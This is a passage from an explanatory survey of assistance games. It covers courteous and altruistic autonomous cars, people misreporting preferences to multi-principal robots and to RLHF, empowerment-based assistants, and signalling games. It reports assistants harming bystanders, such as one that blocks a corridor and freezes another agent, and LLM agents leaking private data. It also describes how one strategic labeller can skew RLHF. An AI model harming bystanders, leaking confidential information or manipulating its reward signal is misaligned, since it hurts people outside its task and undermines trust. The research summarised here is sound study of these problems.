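None of these experiments is an assistance game. Each Gigaflow car pursues its own reward. The cooks in *Overcooked* share a reward, but both know from the start what soup is worth, so neither has a hidden θ to infer. The steering system in Shirado's experiment wasn't designed to learn what anyone wanted. But a robot in an assistance game has to predict how a person with a given θ will act, and the usual assumption that people are noisily rational leaves out much of what these experiments found.

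At the junction, as with the backward code for coffee and tea, the payoffs don't reveal which convention a person follows. A system has to learn this by watching people or through some agreement with them, and guarantees that it will learn the convention need separate assumptions. The work by Cornelisse and colleagues is encouraging because it suggests that a little data may help a lot.

A harder problem is that people's behaviour depends on the machines around them. Shirado and colleagues rated how selfishly each participant drove, and found that driving was purely self-interested 13.6 per cent of the time without assistance and 79.3 per cent of the time with automatic steering. They had assigned participants to the groups at random, so the groups presumably had similar preferences. A robot could allow for some of the difference if it modelled how automatic steering changed the payoffs.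 If it treated both groups as playing the same game, it would infer that the assisted drivers cared far less about other people, and would help them on that basis.

The drivers whose steering assistance had just ended went on driving much as they had with it. Even a robot with an accurate model of what these drivers want would have trouble predicting them unless it also had information about which machines they had been using.

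## Merging in traffic: cars that weigh other drivers' interests

A car that predicted human drivers perfectly would still need a rule about how much their time matters. Suppose it can cut into a queue where two lanes merge, which would save its passenger 2 seconds but delay each of three other drivers by 1 second. A car that counts only its passenger's time cuts in, although the four people together lose a second. Suppose instead that the car gives other people's time a weight w, where 0 means ignoring their time and 1 means counting it the same as the passenger's. It then cuts in only if 2 > 3w, or w < 2/3.

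Suppose all four people own such cars, and each has one chance to cut in front of the other three. The seconds that one of them gains or loses over the four merges are:

| | The other three cars cut in | The other three cars wait |
|---|---|---|
| Her car cuts in | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Her car waits | −3 | 0 |

Whatever the other cars do, each passenger is 2 seconds better off if her car cuts in than if it waits. But if all four cars cut in, every passenger loses a second compared with all four waiting. As with the snow-clearing robots, proving separately that each owner benefits would not reveal this loss. If the passengers care only about their own time, making each car understand its passenger better doesn't help, because each passenger does want the 2 seconds.

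Any weight above 2/3 makes the car give way in this case, but some cases need a higher weight. If cutting in delays the other drivers by D seconds in total, a car with weight w cuts in when D is below 2/w. At w = 0.7 it still cuts in when D is 2.5, which adds half a second to the total delay. Only w = 1 minimises total delay in every case. A weight above 1 can make the car give way even when its passenger would gain more than the others would lose.

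### Inconvenience compared with what?

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* builds concern for one other driver into a planner that predicts her response in much the same way as the car at the four-way stop. The car minimises

C = C_self + λ_c × C_court,

where C_self covers its own safety, speed, comfort and progress, and λ_c is the weight on courtesy. The courtesy term is

C_court = max{0, C_H − C_alt}.

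C_H is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost she could have had in some alternative situation. Subtracting C_alt would make no difference by itself, because it is the same for every plan the car considers. The maximum with zero matters because it gives the car no credit for reducing her cost below C_alt.

The researchers justify this with prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. But the theory still gives gains some weight, while the courtesy term ignores any gain beyond the alternative.

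They consider three alternatives: the car is not on the road at all, it is there only to help her, or it carries on with what it was already doing. If she is driving straight ahead, she usually continues undisturbed under all three. They differ when she wants to turn right into a road on which the car is approaching from her left. Suppose the turn takes her 3 seconds if the car is absent or lets her go, and 6 if she has to wait for it. By driving on, the car delays her by 3 seconds compared with either of the first two alternatives, but does not delay her compared with the third. In the simulation, the car slowed down for her under the first two and went first under the third.

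The first alternative extends Russell's test of benefit to cover a bystander, here the other driver. If the courtesy term is zero, she is no worse off than she would be if the car were not there. This standard is hard to meet on a busy road because every extra car takes up space.

The researchers simulated a road at one-tenth scale, with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. In one lane change, both cars started at 0.85 metres per second. The selfish car merged just in front of the human driver, who braked. As λ_c increased, the car left a larger gap, eventually enough for her to keep her speed. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, but the courteous one slowed down and merged behind her. At a junction, the selfish car turned left across her path and made her brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle until she had passed.

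In another simulation, a car again reversed for someone else's benefit. An obstruction blocked the autonomous car's lane, so it had to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. The courteous car waited for her. When the researchers added a third car behind the autonomous car and set λ_c high enough, the autonomous car also backed up to stop the third car from pulling out in front of her. The third car was also autonomous, and the courtesy term gave it no weight. If a person had been driving it, the same manoeuvre would have helped one driver at another's expense. The researchers acknowledge that being courteous to many people at once is an unsolved problem.

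The researchers also looked for courtesy in human driving. Using inverse reinforcement learning, they fitted cost functions with and without the courtesy term to 100 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California, then tested them on 53 others. The cost function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to those people actually drove. This suggests that people consider the driver behind them, although they may also leave room because they fear being hit.

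The fitted courtesy weight λ_c is a poor measure of how courteous drivers are, because adding the courtesy term changed the other weights so much. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the fitted weight on speed fell by a factor of about 100, and the weight on smooth acceleration rose by about the same factor.

### Four cars that make room for a fifth

The courteous car plans alone, but some merges need several cars to make room. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained a group of cars to do this by reinforcement learning. Each car's reward is, in outline,

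R = r_own cos φ + r_others sin φ.

The angle φ comes from social psychology, where researchers use it to describe how people divide things between themselves and others. At 0° the car is selfish, at 45° it gives both terms equal weight, and at 90° it ignores the term for its own driving. Dividing by cos φ gives the earlier weight, w = tan φ, so the threshold of 2/3 corresponds to about 34°. A second angle sets how the car splits its weight on others between autonomous cars and human drivers.

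In the simulation, four autonomous cars and 20 simulated human drivers travel along a highway while another vehicle tries to join from a ramp. The autonomous cars share their observations but not their planned actions. Each can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. No vehicle can stop, so one that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end of the ramp.

Training several cars at once is difficult because each one's surroundings change as the others learn. Toghi and colleagues therefore updated one car's policy while keeping the others' fixed, copied the new policy to all the cars and repeated the process with the next car. After 15,000 training runs, they tested the cars in 2,000 new runs.

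When the autonomous cars were selfish, or weighed only each other's interests, a human-driven vehicle failed to merge in most runs. When they also weighed human drivers' interests, it failed in 12.2 per cent of runs. In one example, an autonomous car slowed down, held back the traffic behind it and moved left to open a gap. After the other vehicle merged, the autonomous car changed lanes again to pass slower traffic. Despite such delays, both autonomous and human-driven vehicles travelled further on average than they did when the autonomous cars were selfish.

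The comparison favours altruism in two ways. First, Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that a merge would need help from all the autonomous cars, and left out starting positions that made it too easy or impossible. Second, they rewarded a successful merge only through the altruistic terms, so the selfish cars received no reward for letting the vehicle in. This reward was about ten times as influential as anything else in training. The experiment is good evidence that cars can learn to cooperate without announcing their plans, but it can't show how often ordinary merges would benefit.

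It also shows that one considerate car may achieve little. When only the car best placed to help was altruistic, 74.4 per cent of merges failed. An owner who set her own car to give other drivers' interests a high weight would accept the delays, and often the other car would still fail to merge.

### How much depends on the simulated drivers

The human drivers in these tests are simulated with formulas. The Intelligent Driver Model sets their speed, and a second formula determines when they change lanes. The second formula includes a politeness setting, which the researchers drew from measurements of how generous people were in an experiment. The researchers call the simulated drivers conservative and limited.

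In a follow-up, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, varied these settings. Their aggressive drivers keep a gap of half a second and show no politeness. Their conservative drivers keep 3 seconds and weigh other drivers' acceleration equally with their own. The share of runs with a crash changed dramatically:

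| Simulated drivers | 2021 method | New method, one altruistic car | New method, all cars altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 21.3% | 24.1% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 12.7% | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Conservative | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0% |

With the 2021 method, cars crashed 13 times as often among aggressive drivers as among conservative ones. The new method uses a network that takes in a longer visual record of the traffic, and a safety check that replaces any action that would soon lead to a collision. An earlier system with a similar network crashed in 3.1 per cent of runs among aggressive drivers, so the network probably accounts for most of the improvement. A car's ability to interpret traffic and avoid collisions can matter as much as the weight it gives to other people's interests.

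Cars trained among conservative drivers did badly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think these cars had learned to rely on people to make room. Cars trained among moderate or mixed drivers adapted better. The cars' altruism also made more difference among more aggressive drivers, because conservative drivers let the merging vehicle in anyway.

None of these driver types was based on recordings of real people, and their settings don't change in response to the cars. Valiente and colleagues point out that people could take advantage of cars that are too cautious. If drivers learned that autonomous cars would always make a gap for merging cars, they might stop making one themselves, much as people in Shirado's experiment stopped giving way once their cars could swerve for them.

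### Moving drivers for the good of the road

Altruistic cars can also inconvenience people on purpose. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018), autonomous cars rearrange human drivers so that more vehicles fit on the road.

Autonomous cars can follow one another closely in a *platoon*, but need the usual gap behind a human driver. If a fraction α of the cars in a lane is autonomous and the order is random, only α² of the gaps are short. If all the autonomous cars drive together, almost α of them are. With car length L, ordinary gap h and short gap s, the average length of road per car is

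- L + h − α²(h − s) in random order;
- L + h − α(h − s) in the best order.

Lazar and colleagues give a realistic case with L = 4, h = 30 and s = 11. If these are metres and 60 per cent of the cars are autonomous, a kilometre of lane holds about 37 cars in random order and 44 in the best order. This 20 per cent gain is the most that reordering can achieve with these lengths. With other lengths, reordering could at most double the number of cars, and it would approach that limit only if the cars and the short gaps had almost no length. Even 20 per cent may be worth having, because in a standard traffic formula congestion delay rises with the fourth power of traffic divided by capacity. For the same traffic, 20 per cent more capacity cuts the delay by about half.

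The autonomous cars reach the better order by first moving into their assigned lanes. They slow down in front of any human drivers left in a lane meant to be fully autonomous, which should make those drivers impatient enough to move to the right. The autonomous cars then form platoons in whichever lane is still mixed. Lazar and colleagues simulated this with 20 vehicles on two lanes. Capacity was mostly between the values predicted for random order and best order. However, the simulated human drivers were programs that maximised a reward learned from human driving, and each autonomous car's planning accounted for its effect on only one of them.

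A social weight and a courtesy term can lead a car to different decisions about this manoeuvre. Suppose slowing down delays the driver behind by 4 seconds, doesn't delay the car's passenger and saves ten other people 1 second each. A car that weighs everyone's time equally slows down, because the total saving is 6 seconds, but a car that minimises the driver's inconvenience compared with an undisturbed drive does not. The capacity plan has no term for her delay, and she may not know that the car ahead is slow on purpose. Someone who accepts the plan because it shortens journeys on average still has to decide how much delay it may impose on any one driver.

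### Who sets the weight?

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* calls the trade-off between courtesy and selfishness "a meta-parameter that is difficult to set". Designers could learn it from human driving if they wanted a car as courteous as a person, or they could make the car more courteous than that, particularly if nobody is on board. The paper warns that we may not want a car to copy a good model of how people drive.

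Toghi and colleagues chose the weight by training cars at many angles and keeping the one with the fewest crashes and failed merges, counting the two equally. For the journal version of *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2022) used thousands of hours of processor time on this and other settings. The best angle lay between pure selfishness and pure selflessness. That result depends on the simulated drivers and on what the designers counted. They might have chosen a different angle if they had counted the delay to people already on the highway.

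In an assistance game, the weight could instead come from the passenger. If she cares about other drivers, that concern is part of her θ, and a car that serves her will give way about as often as she would want. A passenger on a Sunday outing may be happy to let three drivers merge, while one on the way to a hospital may not be. A fixed weight treats both journeys alike and may make the car act against its passenger's wishes, which an assistance game is supposed to avoid.

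The car would have to learn how much she cares about other drivers from what she does. Suppose she drives herself one day, meets the merge from the opening example and waits. The car considers w = 0 and w = 1 equally likely and assumes that she is noisily rational, with λ = 1 and seconds as the unit of value. Someone with w = 0 would wait 12 per cent of the time and someone with w = 1 would do so 73 per cent of the time, so the probability the car assigns to w = 1 rises from 50 to 86 per cent. But she may have waited because cutting in frightened her. The car would then mistake her fear for concern, and keep giving way on her behalf when she would have been happy for a more skilful driver to cut in. She might also have a reason to mislead a car that learns from her behaviour.

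Even with a perfect estimate, the car's treatment of the other three drivers would depend on who is in it. If the passenger's w is 0.3, a car that serves her faithfully cuts in. The drivers who lose time did not choose the car and have no say in her preferences, which is a strong reason for someone other than the passenger to set at least a minimum w. A common minimum also deals with the problem of the lone altruist, whose car can't open a gap without help from the others. Manufacturers may not choose a high minimum voluntarily, because they sell cars to passengers, not to the drivers in the next lane.

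There are reasons to keep the minimum moderate. The stress results in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* suggest that people may not want unlimited courtesy even when they receive it. A passenger who cares more than the minimum could still have a car that gives way more often. A passenger who cares less would lose 2 seconds each time her car waited at the merge, and would get them back only if other cars followed the same rule.

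## One robot serving several people

A minimum weight on other drivers' time would restrain a car that otherwise works only for its passenger. A robot in a shared house or a hospital ward may have to work for several people from the start, so it has to learn what each of them wants and combine their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to this case.

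In this game, each of N people has a private reward function, R₁ to R_N. The robot maximises a *social welfare function*, which combines everyone's rewards into one number. The utilitarian rule adds the rewards, and the egalitarian rule uses the smallest one. But each person still wants to maximise her own reward. The robot's payoff no longer matches anyone's, so a person may gain by deceiving it.

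### Why a false report can pay

Suppose a robot makes one jug of something for Alice and Bob to share. The drinks are worth this much to them:

| | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

If both report their values truthfully, a robot that maximises the total makes coffee. A robot that follows the egalitarian rule also makes coffee, because the less satisfied person gets 0.6 from coffee, 0.2 from tea and nothing from juice.

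If Alice reports 0 for coffee, the reported total for coffee falls to 0.7 and the robot makes tea. Alice gains 0.4, Bob loses 0.5, and the true total falls from 1.3 to 1.2.

Bob can defend himself by exaggerating too. If he claims 0 for tea and 1 for each of the other drinks, Alice's lie produces a three-way tie. If the robot then chooses at random, she can expect 0.53, which is less than the 0.6 she gets from coffee by telling the truth. So she tells the truth and the robot makes coffee again, but it now has false information about Bob's preferences. On a day without coffee, it would find tea and juice tied at 1 and choose between them at random, although tea is really worth 1.2 to the pair and juice 0.9.

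The person in the office-supply game also chose her action for its effect on the robot's belief, but she and the robot shared a payoff, so it could trust her. When a robot serves two people, a person who acts this way may be teaching the robot or lying to it, and the robot has no general way to tell which.

### What the voting theorem rules out

Alice's best report to the robot depends on what Bob reports. A mechanism, here, is the rule that turns people's reports or demonstrations into the robot's behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism *straightforward* if everyone has one strategy that is best whatever the others do. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, implies that very few mechanisms are straightforward.

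To apply the theorem to robots, the paper separates two sources of value. A person benefits from what she does while demonstrating her preferences and from what the robot does afterwards:

U = α × (value of her own demonstrations) + (1 − α) × (value of the robot's later actions).

The weight α rises with the number of demonstrations she gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. When α is small enough, every straightforward mechanism that involves no chance either restricts the robot to two possible outcomes or makes one person a dictator. Gibbard later proved that straightforward mechanisms that use chance must be random mixtures of two-outcome mechanisms and ones in which a single person chooses. For example, Alice and Bob could draw lots for who picks the drink. Neither would have any reason to lie, but the average total would be 1.05 and they would never get coffee.

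The theorem therefore applies when at least three outcomes are possible, people's preferences may take any form, people do not pay each other, and the demonstrations themselves matter little. It does not show how often a lie would benefit the person telling it, or whether people know enough about each other to find such a lie.

Economists usually address this problem with payments. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss that her presence causes the others. Without Alice, Bob would get juice, worth 0.9 to him. If she is honest, he gets coffee instead and loses 0.2, so she pays 0.2 and keeps 0.4 of her 0.6. If she lies, he gets tea and loses 0.7, so she pays 0.7 and keeps only 0.3. Honesty is better for her, but the scheme assumes that money measures everyone's satisfaction equally well, which is doubtful when one housemate is much richer than the other.

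The same problem affects language models. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that one strategic person among k can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

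They also prove that any method that gives nobody a reason to lie will, in some cases, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of people. The worst cases are extreme, such as a dictator whose preferences oppose everyone else's. In the drinks example, the pair would still get 1.2 out of a possible 1.3 if Alice were the dictator.

One method comes closer to combining honesty with high welfare by taking the median of people's estimated preferences. Suppose three people want the strength of some feature to be 2, 5 and 9. If the third person claims 100, the average jumps from 5.3 to 35.7 but the median stays at 5. The guarantee is approximate, and it requires enough data from each person and a robot that can adjust every feature independently. A choice among three drinks doesn't meet the last condition, since more of one drink means less of another.

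Some special settings avoid the problem. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties whose reported preferences shape a system's output over many rounds, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting, whatever the other reports. The theorem covers only reports, so the way the process unfolds may still give one party more influence.

### Copying several teachers

People can mislead a robot even when it learns from demonstrations rather than reports. Suppose a robot learns to look after a shared garden by matching the average of two demonstrations, each ten hours long. Alice spends 2 hours on the vegetables, and Bob wants the robot to spend 6. If Bob demonstrates 6 hours, the robot will spend only 4, but he can get the 6 he wants by demonstrating 10.

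In general, a demonstrator who wants the robot to end up with feature counts φ* should aim for

N × φ* − (the sum of everyone else's counts).

Fickinger and colleagues used this formula to attack maximum-entropy IRL, the standard algorithm from the earlier grid experiment. They gave the robot one demonstration from each of two simulated people on a small grid with three features. The second person's weights were 0.9, 1 and 0. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first cared only about the first feature, which the second also liked, but when the first cared only about the third, the program found a misleading path that served the second person better.

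In a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, which means the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. Designers therefore can't rely on cheating being too hard to compute. But the attacker in these experiments was a program that knew the learning algorithm and the other person's demonstration. A housemate would rarely know either exactly, though they could easily discover that it helps to exaggerate what they want.

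### Making people live with their choices

People may have less reason to mislead a robot if they experience the consequences of their own demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues study this in a "bandit" game, named after slot machines with several arms. On each turn, the robot either chooses an option or lets one of the people choose. The option takes effect at once, and the robot sees the choice but not how much anyone enjoyed it.

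Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob, and the robot serves the drink that most people pick, breaking ties at random. Bob picks juice and Carol picks coffee. If Alice picks tea, the three-way tie is worth 0.53 to her on average. If she picks coffee, it wins and she gets 0.6. In an ordinary vote, she therefore gains 0.07 by choosing falsely. If she first has to drink what she picks, she loses 0.4 by drinking coffee instead of tea, which is more than the 0.07 she gains.

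The paper turns this into a theorem. Each person has T turns, after which the robot acts once. Let R* be the value of a person's favourite option and Δ the gap between it and her next best. If she picks her favourite on less than a fraction γ of her turns, she loses more than (1 − γ)TΔ. The robot's single action can't repay her more than R*, so she would do better to pick her favourite every time if

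T > R* / ((1 − γ)Δ).

To mislead the robot about her favourite, Alice must pick something else on at least half her turns. Setting γ to ½ gives T > 2R*/Δ, so Alice needs six turns for honesty to be her best strategy, and Bob, whose gap Δ is only 0.2, needs ten. With enough turns for everyone, a majority-style vote can be straightforward without having a dictator or being limited to two outcomes. This doesn't contradict the voting theorem, because the demonstrations now count for a lot in each person's payoff.

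Even if each person chooses only once, having to live with that choice gives them less reason to lie about their preferences. Suppose three people vote on three options, and scale each person's values to add up to 1. Call one person's values v₁, v₂ and v₃, from best to worst. A false vote can help her only if the other two people are split between her second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a tie, worth ⅓ to her on average, while voting for her second choice gets her v₂. In an ordinary vote, she gains by lying if v₂ > ⅓, which is true of a third of all possible preferences. If she also has to live with her own pick, she gains by lying only if v₂ − ⅓ > v₁ − v₂, which is true of a ninth.

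The follow-up gives these two fractions. The first paper reports that demonstrating removes the incentive to lie for a ninth of preferences, but by this calculation the share should be two ninths. The people who can still gain by lying are those who like their top two options almost equally, because they lose little by pretending.

The follow-up calls a mechanism *collegial* if people obtain enough of the total reward through their own actions. Let β be the weight a person puts on her own demonstration, with a weight of 1 on what the robot does next. If no reward exceeds M and the best reward exceeds any lower one by at least γ (here a reward gap, not truthfulness), then every mechanism is straightforward once β > M/γ. With M = 1 and a gap of 0.2, this guarantee requires β > 5. In a grid simulation, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100.

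These bounds are demanding for a machine meant to save people work. In the bandit theorem, the robot acts only once after learning. If it then served a thousand drinks, a successful lie could be worth a thousand times as much, and the number of turns needed to deter it would grow in proportion. The office-supply game was far from collegial, since the person made two items and the robot made about 90. A large β also discourages useful teaching, because people who care mainly about their own demonstrations have no reason to give up anything to inform the robot.

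The follow-up applies the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that pranksters taught within 24 hours to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That would probably have stopped the pranks, but people also hide harmless opinions from their employers. In the drinks game, what Alice loses by lying comes from the drink itself, so she has a reason to be honest, but people who fear a manager have a reason to write whatever the manager likes.

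### What honest choices leave out

Even if nobody lies, the robot may learn too little. Suppose Alice always picks tea on her turns and Bob always picks juice on his. Neither ever picks coffee, so the robot never learns that coffee would be the best compromise. Fickinger and colleagues prove that this can't happen with one perfectly rational person, because the robot only needs to know that person's favourite. With several people, a robot that learns first and then commits to one option will, for some sets of preferences, do worse than it could on every later turn.

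The learning also leaves Alice and Bob worse off. If they have ten turns each, they get a total of 21 from ten jugs of tea and ten of juice, whereas twenty jugs of coffee would have given them 26.

Alice's occasional mistakes would help the robot here. If she were noisily rational with λ = 5, she would pick coffee about 12 per cent of the time and juice less than 1 per cent, so the robot could tell that she minds coffee much less than juice.

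The paper also proposes a way to get more information from people who make no mistakes. The robot lets each person choose in turn, but carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Alice therefore picks tea first and then coffee, because she prefers to have the best option sooner. The robot gives an option 1 point for each person who picks it first, ½ for second and ⅓ for third. It then chooses an option at random, with probability proportional to the option's points. After every round there is also a small chance that the robot chooses arbitrarily, so it ignores the points half the time.

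For Alice and Bob, tea and juice each get 1⅓ points and coffee gets 1. Coffee is the best drink for the pair, but it is the least likely to win because rankings don't show that Bob finds it nearly as good as juice. The expected total is still about 1.13, or 87 per cent of the best possible.

The guarantee is more useful when there are many options. With M options, the best possible total exceeds the expected total by a factor of at most a constant times √(M log M). For 100 options, the square root is about 21, while a purely random choice could give a total 100 times smaller than the best. This guarantee is weak compared with serving one person well, and it depends on a way of comparing people that the robot can't check.

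### Comparing strengths of preference

Adding Alice's 0.6 to Bob's 0.7 makes sense only if the two numbers use the same unit. If Bob's feelings about drinks are half as strong as the table suggests, he values tea, coffee and juice at 0.1, 0.35 and 0.45. The totals become 1.1, 0.95 and 0.45, so the robot should make tea. Yet if Bob is perfectly rational, he makes the same choices as before.

The noisily rational model doesn't solve this problem. It makes the probability of a choice depend on λ × value, so a careful person (high λ) with mild preferences looks the same as a careless person (low λ) with strong ones. This ambiguity doesn't matter when the robot has one principal, because doubling all her values doesn't change which action is best for her, but it can change the robot's decision when there are two.

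In the bandit game, Fickinger and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that each person's values add up to 1. This resembles giving everyone one vote, but it has odd effects. Someone who likes only tea has values of 1, 0 and 0 for tea, coffee and juice. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally and hates juice has ½, ½ and 0, so the robot gives her preference for tea over juice half as much weight as the first person's. No observation of either person could show that this weighting is right.

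Russell lists comparison between people among the open problems, along with "relative preferences and positional goods". A positional good is one that people value because they have more of it, or a better one, than others do. For example, a robot serving two neighbours can't give both of them the biggest house in the street.

He also lists the preferences of evil individuals. Suppose Carol doesn't care what she drinks but enjoys watching Alice go without, and values this at 0.5 when the robot makes juice. This raises the total for juice from 0.9 to 1.4, above the total for coffee, so the robot serves juice. Taken literally, the first of Russell's three principles would support this, because it makes no exception for malicious preferences.

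Russell refers readers to several thinkers on these questions, including the economist John Harsanyi, whose 1977 essay argued that a social total should exclude sadism, envy and malice. A robot that followed Harsanyi would ignore Carol's 0.5 and make coffee. To do that, it would have to know why she chose juice, but her choice would look the same whether she made it out of spite or thirst. Somebody would also have to decide which motives count as malicious.

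Organisations often avoid these comparisons by ranking people. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities, with weights and access rules set by someone else. They tested 26 language models on following instructions from people of different rank, protecting confidential information and arranging meetings. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it.

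Even with the rules settled, the models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they disclosed more private information as conversations grew longer. Some simulated users also made false claims of authorisation, misreporting their rank rather than their preferences. Leaks could make it easier to lie about preferences as well, since Alice has to know roughly what Bob wants before she can tell which false report will benefit her. The benchmark measures how well models apply a given rule, but doesn't address how to choose the weights.

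### When help for one person traps another

Some researchers avoid the difficulty of inferring preferences by building robots that increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. It is the mutual information between her actions A and the later state S′, given the current state s:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

A person who can reliably reach any of eight places has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while someone locked in a cupboard has 0. The idea is that someone with more options can pursue her goals, whatever they are. According to Russell, one of the basic results about assistance games is that a robot will take "empowering" actions on a person's behalf even if it knows nothing about her preferences.

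*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examines how an assistant that serves one person affects others nearby. In its simulations, an assistant serves a user but not a bystander. The user and the bystander each want to reach a goal square, which they can occupy together, so one can succeed without the other failing.

In one layout, the user started trapped in a corner behind boxes. The assistant learned to push a box aside to let the user out, but the box then blocked the corridor that the bystander needed. The assistant could have helped the user equally well by moving out of the way. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective did not reward doing so. In another layout, the researchers let the assistant freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it learned to do so more and more often during training.

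The bystander was worse off under all four objectives tested, which measured the user's options in different ways. The researchers then made 110 versions of the first layout by moving the goal and a key that both people had to collect. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, where the assistant could not push the box. Such harm can therefore occur even when the two people's goals don't conflict. The tests don't measure how often it would occur elsewhere, because the researchers designed the original layouts by hand around narrow passages and started the user in a trap.

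One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, which in effect makes her a second principal. This change increased her empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 harmful layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take.

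This kind of joint objective avoids some of the trouble with Alice and Bob. Nobody can lie to the assistant about what she wants, because it never tries to find out, and bits provide a common unit for the sum. But a bit can matter more to one person than to another. A patient may need her only route to the bathroom far more than a nurse needs a third route to the storeroom, and an assistant that counts only routes doesn't take that into account.

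## A human and an assistant who must learn a shared code

When a robot serves one person and shares her payoff, she has no reason to lie to it, but the two can still misunderstand each other completely. Suppose a person wants tea on some mornings and coffee on others. She puts out a red cup or a blue one, and her assistant then makes one of the drinks. Both earn 1 if it is the drink she wants and 0 if it isn't. The colour of the cup doesn't affect the taste.

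| | Assistant reads red as tea, blue as coffee | Assistant reads red as coffee, blue as tea |
|---|---|---|
| She uses red for tea, blue for coffee | 1 | 0 |
| She uses red for coffee, blue for tea | 0 | 1 |

Either code works perfectly if both players use it. If they use different codes, they earn 0 every morning, which is worse than if the assistant ignored the cups and guessed, because a guess would be right half the time. In the block game, one round of reasoning was enough to find the code, because the reverse code would have spoiled the square. Here neither code has an advantage, so the players have to learn which one to use, just as drivers have to learn the rule for who goes first at an unmarked junction.

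The philosopher David Lewis introduced such signalling games in 1969 to ask how people could create a common language. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the version with two states, two messages and two actions and identifies the same two perfect codes.

Very simple learners can find one of these codes. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studies players who choose each action with probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far. The person could do this with two urns, one for tea mornings and one for coffee mornings, each starting with a red ball and a blue ball. She draws a ball from that morning's urn to choose the colour of the cup, then puts it back, adding another of the same colour if the right drink arrives. The assistant chooses the drink in the same way, using one urn for each colour of cup. Argiento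 and colleagues had already proved that this pair eventually reaches a perfect code.

With three equally likely drinks and three cups, the players may fail to learn a perfect code, even though one exists. Hu and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, the players settle on a code in which tea and coffee share one cup while juice has the other two. They then get the right drink only two thirds of the time.

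### Measuring the pair against its best code

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Russell, looks for learning rules that guarantee a limit on how much the pair loses while learning. The game lasts T rounds, with N possible preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions. In each round the human sees her current preference θ_t and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ_t, then acts. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1, which may depend on her action as well as the assistant's. Her preference may change every round, but the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins.

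Unlike the robot in the original CIRL game, the assistant sees the reward after each round. If it makes coffee and earns 0, it learns that coffee was wrong for that cup on that day. It can't always tell what another action would have earned, but the human can, because she knows θ_t.

This feedback makes learning much easier, but in a real kitchen someone would have to supply it. If the person rated each drink, the assistant would be maximising a number she enters, and Russell's concern about machines that manipulate their reward signal would apply again.

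The paper measures success by *assistance regret*:

R = α × (total reward of the best fixed joint policy in hindsight) − (total reward the pair earned).

A joint policy here is a complete code, with one rule that maps the human's preferences to her actions and another that maps her actions to the assistant's. The pair must reach a fraction α of the best total, where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are three drinks but only two cups, and over 100 mornings the human wants tea 50 times, coffee 30 times and juice 20 times. The best code gives tea and coffee a cup each and earns 80. Regret is measured against a target of α times that score. If α is 1, a pair that earned 60 while learning has a regret of 20. If α is 0.63, the target is about 50, which the pair has exceeded.

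### A guarantee of 63 per cent

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. Without prior agreement, regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players agree beforehand on a map from sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows only as √T. In both cases regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least 63 per cent of what it would have earned with the best code.

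The two rates differ by a factor of ten at T = 10,000, where T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100. To halve its average regret, the first pair needs 16 times as many rounds and the second needs four times as many. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, even when the human has only one possible action, because the assistant still has to learn from experience which drink she wants more often.

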